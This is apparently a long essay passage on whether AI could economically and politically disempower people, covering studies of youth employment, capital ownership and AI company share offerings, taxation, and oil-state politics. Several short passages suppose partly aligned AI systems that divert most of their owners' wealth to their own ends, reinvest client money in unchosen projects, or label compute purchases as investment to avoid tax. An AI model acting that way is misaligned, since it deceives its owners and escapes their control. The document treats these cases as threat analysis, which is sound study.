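The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They used monthly records from the American payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, which together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could plausibly do, then compared employment in each group before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

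The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6 percent after November 2022, and in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

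Employers did this mainly by hiring fewer people. Young workers left or lost exposed jobs less often than before, and the adjustment did not come through base pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, on whether people in each occupation mostly hand tasks over to Claude or use it for help. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, and was flat or rising where they mostly used it for help.

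It is less clear that AI caused the gap. Among firms observed since 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Education might be the real explanation, or adjusting for it might hide part of AI's effect, because AI is especially good at what colleges teach. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed occupations had moved apart at times before ChatGPT existed. But exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the end of a pandemic boom does not fully explain the later fall.

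*You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, reports a similar pattern in matched government records of employers and employees. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent over ten quarters in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI. Hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT came out, when very few companies could yet have reorganized their work around a chatbot. Some may have held back on hiring in anticipation, but part of the drop may have had another cause.

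The French results are close to the American ones. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the work. In the underlying study of more than 1,500 occupations, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap was smaller at older ages. Fewer contracts ended as well, and companies that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

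Canadian evidence fits the American pattern less closely. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed the occupation was to AI. Growth was weaker for younger employees, as in the United States, but also for less educated employees, who are less likely to hold exposed jobs. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*).

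Evidence from Norway makes it harder to blame AI for the American decline. About 35 percent of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average of 15 percent. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that researchers used three methods to compare young workers in more and less exposed occupations, and found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable. If AI use alone had caused the American decline, Norway should have had one too. American employers may use AI differently, or something else may have reduced hiring in the United States.

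All of these studies measure pace, specifically how far AI had replaced human work within about three and a half years of ChatGPT's release. Neither side's case depends on that. A proponent would expect AI to take over beginners' tasks before their managers' tasks. A skeptic would expect a useful new tool to disrupt some entry-level jobs while total employment kept growing, as happened with earlier tools. The results are therefore about as likely under either view, even if AI caused the whole American decline. They are stronger evidence against the claims that AI has no effect on employment and that mass unemployment has already begun, but few people in this dispute hold either position.

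The difference between younger and older workers bears more directly on how completely AI will replace human work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that can be written down, which beginners bring from college, and complements knowledge that people gain only through practice. If AI cannot acquire that practical knowledge, experienced people will remain necessary, and skeptics will have one of the lasting bottlenecks their argument needs. But people gain practical knowledge in the junior jobs that employers are now filling less often. According to ProMarket, a working paper by Magnus Lodefalk and three co-authors also finds slower hiring of the youngest workers and little effect on total jobs. ProMarket warns that the next generation may have fewer chances to build skills and professional networks. Employers could then run short of experienced people and use AI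 for senior work too, even if it did that work no better than today's experts.

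## Whether people keep their property and its income

People who cannot earn a living can still live on what they own, as retired people, landlords and heirs already do. Davidson thinks this undermines the case for economic disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would stop earning wages, but he found little in their paper to explain why the money would go to AI systems instead of to the systems' owners.

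### The argument from ownership

Davidson argues that if AI does all the work and draws no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital, such as data centers, factories and companies. They do not need to understand the new economy, because AI can invest for them, as venture capitalists now invest other people's money. If AI systems did earn wages, competition would push those wages down toward the cost of the computing power the systems run on, since someone could always build more chips and run another copy. If AI wages still stayed high, governments could tax them at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

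Davidson does not see why competition would lead people to let AI own things. An owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still collect the profits.

Only a small fraction of people own much capital, so the argument is compatible with the power concentration Davidson expects. He would have the state tax AI, give everyone a sum of money that they must invest, and let them spend only the interest. People would then have incomes that did not depend on what the government chose to give them each year.

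In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge grants that humanity could become a class of rentiers, contributing little and living well on the surplus of an AI economy. He calls this perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human perspective, but he does not think people can rely on ownership alone to bring it about.

### How quickly a share can shrink

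The disagreement is easier to follow with a formula. Let h be the yearly growth rate of the wealth that people control and m the growth rate of the wealth that they do not. The odds are the first amount of wealth divided by the second, so a human share of 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1. After t years,

odds = odds today × exp[(h − m) × t].

The table starts from a human share of 99 percent.

| How much faster machine wealth grows | Human share after 50 years | Human share after 100 years | Years until people hold half |
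|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point a year | 98% | 97% | 460 |
| 5 percentage points a year | 89% | 40% | 92 |
| 20 percentage points a year | 0.4% | almost nothing | 23 |

People keep 99 percent of wealth forever if human and machine wealth grow equally fast, and they keep all of it if AI systems control nothing to begin with, however fast machine wealth could have grown. The dispute is therefore over whether a gap in growth rates would open and whether it would last. Even a 20-point gap would leave people with 93 percent after ten years, which supports Davidson's view that people would have time to respond to a gradual loss.

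People's wealth could grow more slowly than machines' wealth because people spend more of it. If both earn 20 percent a year, but people spend 5 percent of their wealth each year and the machines reinvest everything, people's wealth grows 15 percent a year and the machines' grows 20 percent. People could also earn lower returns because they cannot buy the fastest-growing assets, or because the AI systems managing their money keep some of it. Taxes can widen or narrow the gap. In the example above, a tax that took a quarter of the machines' returns would close it, even if people received none of the revenue.

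### Could AI systems build up wealth of their own?

Davidson's point about wages is meant to show that the gap never arises, because an AI that spends everything it earns on the computing power it needs has nothing left to save. Duvenaud replied that the same reasoning would prove companies can never grow, since competition pushes their revenue down toward their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference, and gain lasting advantages from their size or their networks of customers.

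Thin margins are also compatible with fast growth. A supermarket might keep only 2 cents of every dollar in sales, but if it sells $10 of goods a year for every dollar invested, it earns 20 percent on its capital. Davidson accepted that AI wages would probably stay somewhat above the minimum, but expected them to be close to it.

Duvenaud also compared people to monkeys. Even if humans had multiplied until they could barely feed themselves, this would not have protected monkeys, because poor humans would still have dominated the economy. Davidson answered that no part of the human economy exists to supply monkeys, whereas an AI economy would supply the people who own it. This is a good answer as long as those people can still direct what they own, rather than only hold legal title to it.

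Competition over wages therefore slows the growth of AI wealth but does not prevent it. The law is a stronger barrier, because an AI system that cannot own property cannot save. But companies can own property, and a company run entirely by AI could reinvest its profits for decades while paying its human shareholders little and giving them no say in its decisions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also raised the possibility that some people or AI systems would value accumulating wealth for its own sake. Even a few could matter, because they would spend less than everyone else, so their wealth would compound faster.

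### Buying a share of the AI companies

When Davidson suggested that AI could invest on people's behalf, Duvenaud pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good the advice they got. He blamed rules meant to protect consumers and regulations that discourage companies from selling shares to the public. Such rules could shut people out of the main source of new wealth without anyone intending it or any AI disobeying.

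A reader who sided with Davidson replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, since an AI would find it harder than a human to qualify as an approved investor. Duvenaud suggested that the AI systems inside a successful company could copy themselves and build on their advantage, but the reader saw no reason why they would outgrow people who had the same access and their own AI help. Davidson's side has the better argument here. Rules that exclude both ordinary people and AI systems concentrate power in the few people they let in, which doesn't explain how humanity as a whole would lose its wealth.

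Much of Duvenaud's example is also out of date. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. It allocated about 20 percent of the shares in its first sale to individual investors (The Business Times, *SpaceX investors at US retail brokers got at least one IPO share*, 2026), while most companies reserve only 5 to 10 percent for them (Choe, *SpaceX wants regular investors to help its stock launch*, 2026). Fidelity, a large American broker, let customers with as little as $2,000 in their accounts apply for shares, when its minimum for other offerings had been $100,000 or $500,000.

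Anthropic followed on November 19. Its offering raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), with up to 20 percent set aside for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Many Americans may soon own Anthropic shares without choosing to, because index funds and workplace retirement plans could buy them (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). OpenAI was still private in early December, and its listing was only a possibility (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*).

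Ordinary investors can now buy shares in two of the three companies Duvenaud named, but they got in late and received only a small stake. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, while private investors had bought in six months earlier at a valuation of $965 billion. The shares on sale were about 6 percent of the company, and the portion for individuals was at most a little over 1 percent of the company. Those who bought when trading opened on the stock exchange paid $111.50 a share, a third more than the offering price.

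Anthropic's shares also give public shareholders little control over the company. All the publicly traded shares together can never carry more than 49.9 percent of the votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A single special share carries the other 50.1 percent and no right to any profits. It belongs to a company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders, and any four of them can decide how it votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). A separate trust elects most of the board. Anthropic warns in its filing that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

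These shareholders get income but not effective ownership. Unequal voting rights have also become common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41 percent of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. But the founders and trustees who hold the votes at Anthropic are people, so this arrangement is evidence for the concentration Davidson expects and little evidence about whether machines will end up in charge.

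### Who would own capital after full automation

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and his co-author Patel examine what happens to inequality if machines can produce everything people value. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth keeps concentrating because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because a shortage of workers kept lowering the return on extra machines and raising wages. But they think he will be right once machines can produce without workers, because this correction will disappear.

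Most people would enter such an economy with very little. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022, 42 percent held no stocks. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of the publicly traded stock held by American households, and the poorer half own 1 percent. That poorer half has about half of its wealth in real estate, mostly homes. Trammell and Patel doubt that an ordinary house in Kansas City would gain much value from an automation boom, because it contributes nothing to making chips or robots and the very rich would not want it.

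The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, if everyone has the same, to 1, if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. Trammell and Patel suggest that it might settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. The highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

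In practice the rich save more, and the formula for human and machine wealth also applies to rich and poor people. If the stock holdings of the richest 1 percent grew 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, their share of stocks would rise from 54 percent to 76 percent in 50 years and to 90 percent in 100.

Trammell and Patel also expect the rich to keep earning higher returns. Much growth comes from young companies that take business from established ones, and most of these young companies are private while they grow fastest. An index fund, which holds shares in every large listed company, therefore owns the companies that are losing business and buys the growing ones late. Kulveit makes a similar point, citing Millidge's post on how hard it is to own a representative slice of an economy that is changing radically. In the United States, the share of corporate capital held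 by private companies rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in 2025. Trammell and Patel attribute the trend largely to technology whose value outsiders cannot easily judge. They add that if a few people held nearly all wealth, companies would have little reason to go public to raise the small amount everyone else had.

Trammell and Patel gave xAI as an example of an investment closed to American retirement savers, but SpaceX's listing made that example out of date within six months. Two listings show that companies needing enormous sums still want the public's savings, though they do not reverse a 25-year trend. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI could also make it easier to judge private companies or pool small savings.

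Trammell and Patel argue that the world's wealth eventually goes to those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk, and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. They are describing people, so their conclusion mostly supports Davidson. But AI systems could meet the last three conditions better than any family. Trammell and Patel note that committing to a policy may be easier for AI, and they expect a growing share of income to go to trusts and foundations that spend slowly. If an AI managed a trust under instructions from someone long dead, the trust would legally have human beneficiaries, but no living person could redirect its wealth. Non-human wealth could begin with such trusts, even if no country granted property rights to AI.

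### Title without control

Kulveit also applies his comparison with the British monarch to owners. He thinks people could nominally keep receiving income while losing any say over how it is collected or spent.

The Crown's land is a closer parallel to private property. In 1760 George III handed its revenue to Parliament in return for a fixed annual payment. The land still formally belongs to the monarch, who cannot sell it or keep its profits. George III gave up the revenue without being overthrown. The agreement suited him because the land no longer brought in enough to pay for the government he was supposed to fund from it.

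But George III's descendants still live in palaces. The history of the Crown Estate is evidence that owners can lose control peacefully and that their heirs can keep a comfortable income for more than 250 years afterward.

In an AI economy, the equivalent would be owners who cannot understand or replace the systems that manage their wealth. Davidson thinks investing through AI would fail only if the AI was badly misaligned. In making the best case for gradual disempowerment, however, he described how partly aligned AI could be just as bad for owners. To keep up with their rivals, they would have to use systems that delivered a little value to them and diverted more than 99 percent to the systems' own ends, and careful owners who refused would fall behind. He did not think this very likely.

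Even a small diversion could matter over time. If AI managers reinvested 5 percent of their clients' wealth each year in projects the clients never chose, that would produce at least the 5-point gap in the table.

### What happened to kings and landowners

English kings lost the power to rule mostly through force or the fear of it, but they lost control of their income more quietly, as George III did. One reader of Kulveit's exchange with Davidson thought persuasion also played a part, because many of the best writers were commoners who argued for giving power to the people, and they convinced some of the aristocrats who read them.

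Duvenaud's better example is the English aristocracy. He told Wiblin that before the Industrial Revolution the aristocrats owned all the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, but they mostly did not share in the enormous new wealth that followed. As he understands it, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer.

He is right that their share of wealth fell, but industrialization did not make them poorer at first. Farm rents generally rose until the 1870s, and landowners who had coal or land where cities were expanding became extremely rich. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal to carry coal from his own mines, and the Grosvenor family still owes its fortune to land in London. Landowners became poorer in absolute terms later, when cheap American grain lowered rents and governments began to tax large inheritances. Britain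 introduced an estate duty in 1894 with a top rate of 8 percent, which had risen to 80 percent by 1949.

Trammell and Patel describe wealth, and ultimately political power, passing from landowners to a middle class that valued thrift, experiment and hard work. The landowners were a ruling class with secure property rights and seats in Parliament, and nobody took their estates by force. They still lost their dominance over about a century and a half, partly because land was the wrong asset to own. This is the best historical support for the proponents' claim that property rights do not guarantee a share of new wealth.

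The landowners could not easily have bought a share of the whole industrial economy. From 1720 to 1825, English law made it difficult to form companies with freely tradable shares, and most early factories belonged to families and small partnerships. A modern saver can invest across the economy far more easily. The people who overtook the landowners also had ambitions of their own and kept their profits, whereas AI systems would initially work for human owners. The comparison is therefore a stronger warning to people whose wealth is in their homes than to people who own shares in AI companies.

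### How often states take property

States have seized property often enough that owners face a real risk. French revolutionaries took the Church's land, the Bolsheviks took almost everything, and Mexico took over foreign oil companies in 1938. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted more than 1,500 foreign-owned companies that developing countries took over between 1960 and 1976. These were a small minority of the foreign companies there, and such takeovers became much rarer in the 1980s.

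Most large seizures followed a revolution, a defeat in war or the end of colonial rule. The victims were usually foreigners, minorities or members of a fallen elite, and governments tended to take assets that owners could not move, such as land, mines and oil wells. Stable democracies have rarely taken property from most of their own citizens without paying. Britain compensated shareholders when it nationalized coal and the railways in the 1940s. Japan also compensated landlords in its land reform after the Second World War, but inflation then destroyed most of the value of what they received.

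This record gives skeptics some support, because a majority of voters would be much harder to expropriate than a foreign oil company. But governments were more willing to seize an asset when they could run it without its owner. Mexico had to find engineers to replace the foreign ones, whereas a government with capable AI could run almost any business without its shareholders. The owners in Duvenaud's scenario are a small group nominally in charge of a machine economy that they neither understand nor run, and he compared them to a useless head of state. Still, he admitted to Wiblin that he had no decisive argument against people collecting a small rent forever.

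Kulveit argues that property and taxation both depend on the state, so people who live on income from property or on tax-funded payments would depend on the state more. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on the state's protection. Duvenaud answered that wages limit the damage from losing property. A worker who earns $60,000 a year and loses $100,000 in savings has lost less than two years' pay, while someone who lives entirely on $60,000 of dividends and loses the shares has lost their whole income. Duvenaud's answer is convincing because, even if the law were as reliable as before, a single failure would do far more harm, and the victims could not recover by going back to work.

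### Taxing AI income

Taxes could protect people who own nothing and close a gap in growth rates before it did much damage. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier in one respect. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard and start businesses, but this reason disappears when machines do both.

Collecting the money would be harder. Duvenaud compares taxing machine income to taxing corporate profits. A person's spending is fairly easy to distinguish from a business expense, but an AI system that buys more computing power for its own purposes could call the purchase an investment. Davidson agrees that such purchases could shift the economy toward what AI systems want without being taxed.

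Investors can also avoid taxes by moving their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and sends all new investment to one after the other raises its taxes. Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade at a 5 percent return, but after only a year at a 100 percent return. Investors could also build robot factories almost anywhere, perhaps including international waters or space, because the factories would not need a skilled local workforce. Large countries can now put pressure on small tax havens, but a haven that attracted most of the world's machines could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

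A tax on land could raise only a limited amount, even though land cannot be moved to avoid it. Natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, and a tax that took more than the land earns would make it worthless to own. Trammell and Patel therefore favor a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. They think countries would have to coordinate to enforce it.

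Such a tax would also slow growth more than it does today. When machines can build more machines, an economy grows faster the more its owners reinvest, so a government that wants growth has a reason to avoid taxing the people who save the most. That reason would not apply to people who live on their dividends.

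## Whether governments still answer to citizens they do not need

People who live on dividends or state payments depend on the government to keep protecting their shares or making those payments. Proponents doubt that it would do so for long once it no longer needed people's work, taxes and military service.

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers conceded rights to their subjects in return for the taxes and soldiers they needed for war. They also cite South Korea and Taiwan, where dictatorships educated their people to promote economic growth and gave way to democracy about two generations later. States also need their citizens' cooperation every day. Tax offices would collect little if most people refused to pay, and soldiers can stand aside while others overthrow the government.

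Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours a military version of this history, which he credited to the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In the 1700s Prussia began educating ordinary people because armies of trained musketeers had become the best way to fight. The elite disliked this but could not risk losing wars. Duvenaud argues that if competition once forced rulers to empower people, it could also force them to take that power away.

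Prussia is awkward evidence for this. Its need for soldiers may explain why it made schooling compulsory in 1763, but it had no elected national parliament until 1848, and from 1849 to 1918 it gave richer taxpayers' votes more weight.

Scarce labor has also had opposite effects in different places. After the Black Death, English landlords tried to hold wages down by law and failed, and serfdom slowly died out. In much of eastern Europe, landlords who were short of workers eventually tied peasants more tightly to the land. The cotton economy of the American South depended on enslaved people, who had no political influence. Being needed gives people power only if they can withhold what others need from them. Need alone therefore did not create democracy, but people with nothing left to withhold would lose one means of defending it.

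### Other reasons why democracies last

*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that the rich extended the vote because they feared revolt. When unrest threatens, they can promise to share their wealth, but nobody has reason to believe they will keep the promise once the unrest ends. Extending the vote makes the promise credible because it gives the poor a lasting say over taxes and spending. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 fits this account. It followed riots across the countryside, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he was reforming to prevent a revolution.

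On this account, people could lose their jobs but keep their influence as long as they could still threaten the government. They would risk losing that influence once machines took over policing and soldiering. That could happen before or after ordinary work is automated, so a forecaster should estimate the timing of each separately.

Ansell and Samuels (2014), in *Inequality and Democratization*, argue that democratization is mainly driven by newly rich groups who want protection from a state they do not control. If they are right, parliaments and courts would survive as long as several rival groups of owners wanted protection from one another. But those owners could protect themselves without giving everyone else a vote, just as many nineteenth-century parliaments represented only men of property.

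A constitution might hold a government to its promises, but only if someone enforces it. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that constitutions work by defining which acts are violations, so that citizens all resist at the same time. A ruler who expects joint resistance obeys the rules. On Weingast's account, constitutions would weaken if citizens could no longer punish violations. But AI could also strengthen constitutions if a country built military and police systems that refused unlawful orders. Such systems might be more dependable than frightened conscripts, provided that no official could secretly change their instructions.

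The remaining explanation is that people, especially politicians, believe in democracy. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán (2013) argued in *Democracies and Dictatorships in Latin America* that leaders' commitment to democracy explained its survival there better than national income did. Wiblin similarly told Duvenaud that he did not think Britain would soon cancel its elections if AI replaced all British workers very quickly. Duvenaud agreed but expected support for democracy to wane over time. That belief could therefore delay the loss of democracy for decades, but no one knows how well it would pass to generations who had never worked, paid taxes or served in the military.

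Pensioners are a good example for skeptics of how elections can protect people whom the state does not need. Retired people do not work or fight, and public pensions take about 8 percent of national income in the average rich country. Yet politicians are usually afraid to cut pensions, because pensioners vote in large numbers. But workers, whom the state does need, also have reason to support pensions, because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. The example therefore does not show how a government would treat its citizens if it needed none of them.

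Wealth seems to protect democracies too. Przeworski and Limongi (1997) found in *Modernization* that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. An AI economy could make every country richer than that. But in nearly all the countries they studied, wealth came from the work of an educated population, so their finding fits the proponents' explanation as well as the skeptics'. Separating the two explanations requires evidence from countries that became rich without needing much from their people.

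### Politics when income comes from the state

Duvenaud compares people on a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, to baby birds cheeping in a nest, where whatever one gets, the others go without. Today people can usually get rich without making anyone poorer, which makes it easy for their neighbors to tolerate how they live. If everyone depended on one pot of money to which they contributed nothing, each group would have a reason to argue that the others deserved less, and the government would have to decide which ways of life to subsidize. Duvenaud concedes that people could campaign together for a bigger pot, so their interests would not be wholly opposed.

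Wiblin asked why citizens would lose power when they would have more time to organize than ever before, AI to help them and perhaps substantial wealth. Duvenaud answered that their effectiveness would provoke the crackdown. He thinks states can tolerate protest while most people have jobs to go back to, but that a state would collapse if 30 or 40 percent of people had the time to block roads all day and it let them. He expects any governing party to face this pressure, rather than one particular party to seize power and stay there.

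Governments would also have less reason to leave people alone. Duvenaud believes Canada ended its COVID lockdowns sooner than health officials wanted because it needed people at work. He also points to the Canadian truckers who occupied the center of Ottawa to protest a vaccine requirement. They could do so because they had trucks, which they would not have in an automated economy.

Separating organizing from bargaining power resolves the tension. More free time can bring more people to a demonstration, but it does not increase what the government loses by ignoring them. A strike costs the state money every day, but people without jobs cannot strike. They can still block a road, though their influence then depends on how easily the government can clear it. Duvenaud's account therefore relies more on automated policing than on automated work. Wiblin also doubted that rivalry between countries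 would be fierce enough to force a government into repression that its population opposed and had the means to resist.

People without work might not become politically active in large numbers. *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933), the classic study of a community without work, describes an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had almost unlimited free time, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before and dropped out of political organizations. They were also very poor and had lost work they valued, so people with a comfortable income might behave differently.

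Alaska is a closer parallel. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, to help close a budget deficit. The dividend has dominated Alaskan politics ever since, as Duvenaud would expect. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and the winner, Mike Dunleavy, had promised to restore the full amount. Even so, Alaska did not restrict protest or voting. A dividend of one or two thousand dollars is small compared with a salary, though, and Alaskans still work.

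### What happened in oil states

Oil-funded states are the closest thing to a test of the premise, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens much. Political scientists usually expect this to make citizens less politically active, which is almost the opposite of Duvenaud's prediction. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) describes a field experiment in which 1,863 Indonesian villagers monitored officials more closely when researchers drew attention to taxes, but not when they emphasized windfall revenue. Citizens could lose influence either way, but a surge of activism would be a warning sign on Duvenaud's account and reassuring on the political scientists' account.

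The modern statistical debate began with *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001), which compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Countries that exported more oil were more authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East. Ross tested three explanations: that oil revenue let governments keep taxes low and buy support, that it paid for repression, and that it brought wealth without the social changes that usually accompany industrial growth.

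Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, so comparing countries with each other makes it hard to isolate oil's effect. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared countries with their own past, using records going back as far as 1800. If oil harmed democracy, rising oil income should have left a country less democratic than it would otherwise have been. They found no such pattern. They judged that at most eight of 53 resource-reliant countries might have suffered politically from their resources.

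In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. Countries produced almost no oil for most of the two centuries. No country produced $100 worth per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments across the developing world nationalized their oil industries or forced the companies to accept better terms.

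Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. When Andersen and Ross defined oil producers as countries producing at least $500 worth per person, the difference was fivefold. They also criticized Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country comparison for lacking a control group. The oil states had become slightly more democratic over time, but other countries had changed much more.

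Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument. The theory concerns governments that receive oil money, so decades in which foreign companies took it are a poor test. Reverse causation is also an unlikely explanation, because oil companies explore less in badly governed countries, as Ross notes in his review. He also cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies that found a negative overall effect of oil on democracy. Between 1960 and 2008, no dictatorship with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy.

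But these results mostly concern dictatorships that stayed dictatorships. The proponents' argument requires established democracies to stop responding to their citizens, and the evidence on democracies is mixed. Some of the studies in Ross's review found that oil made democracies more stable, others found no effect, and a few found that it helped rich democracies with strong institutions but harmed weaker ones.

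In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner doubt that oil generally harms democracy, even among dictatorships, and argue that the effect is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They see the small Gulf principalities as a case of survivorship bias, which distorts a comparison that includes only the states that survived. After correcting for it, they no longer find that oil harms democracy. Latin American oil producers became democratic after the early 1980s, and oil may have helped some new democracies last. Timor-Leste, one of the world's most oil-dependent countries, has changed governments through elections since it became independent in 2002.

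Local evidence also suggests that institutions matter. Brazil's division of offshore oil royalties among its municipalities is close to random. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, found that the extra money helped sitting officials win re-election where institutions were weak. They had expected officials there to spend it on favors for supporters. Politicians who can buy support have less need to earn it, so this electoral advantage is a plausible early step toward the end of democracy, though still a long way from it.

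### Why Norway is not Saudi Arabia

Duvenaud himself contrasts Saudi Arabia with Norway, which he calls the same thing done well. In Saudi Arabia, a class of well-connected people live on undemanding government jobs and risk losing them if they cause trouble. Norway already had a strong democracy when it found oil, and it committed to sharing the money.

When Phillips Petroleum discovered Norway's first big oil field in 1969, parliament had controlled the cabinet for 85 years and women had voted in national elections for 56. The state put its oil revenue into a fund and now aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund's value each year. That pays for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the budget, and taxes pay for most of the rest. On the Arabian Peninsula, by contrast, oil money reached ruling families before citizens had any strong institution through which to claim it. Kuwait's elected assembly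 has been unusually assertive for the region, but the emir suspended it in May 2024 for up to four years.

Skeptics can fairly say that Norway's strong institutions predate its oil revenue and survived it. But Norway still needs its people, who staff its hospitals, companies and army, and whose taxes fund most government spending. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can share a windfall, but not that it would stay responsive to citizens who contributed nothing.

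Citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman have long received free health care, subsidies and public jobs. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, are therefore wrong to list the two states with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new benefits. His government did not depend on income taxes, but it feared revolt. By this analogy, citizens would most likely live comfortably but have no influence, at least for as long as their rulers have something to fear.

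Oil states still need some people to work and fight, so they understate how little a government might answer to its citizens in an AI economy. In late 1978 striking Iranian oil workers cut off most of the Shah's exports, and within months his soldiers stopped defending him. A government with automated oil fields and an automated army would not have had either problem. Dissatisfied citizens of oil states can also move to countries that want their labor, but they would lose that option if no country wanted human labor.

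In another respect, the comparison with oil states is too alarming. Oil money usually goes straight to the government through a state company, whereas AI profits go to private companies, which the government has to tax. Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hinder democracy only after governments captured the profits. If AI companies stay private, politicians may not gain the same independence from voters. But they could come to depend on the companies instead, which would leave voters no better off.

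Drago and Laine (2025) apply the analogy in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, arguing that once AI can replace workers, companies and governments will have little reason to invest in people, just as rulers with oil have little reason to build schools. They expect companies to stop hiring juniors first, then to replace existing employees from the bottom of the hierarchy up. They do not think this is inevitable, and propose spreading AI tools widely so that ordinary people stay economically useful, and strengthening democratic institutions before the need for workers disappears. Their argument is mostly about powerful people who stop needing everyone else, so it supports the forecast that power will become concentrated more than the forecast that the powerful will lose control too.

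### How far governments respond now

The best-known study of political responsiveness is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favored a specific change in national policy. For each question, they checked whether the government adopted the change within four years, estimated the preferences of people at the middle of the income distribution and of those richer than 90 percent of the population, and recorded which side the main interest groups took.

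Gilens and Page found that the government adopted about 18 percent of the policy changes that one in five affluent Americans favored, and about 45 percent of those that four in five favored. Once they accounted for the preferences of the affluent and of interest groups, the preferences of middle-income Americans had almost no effect.

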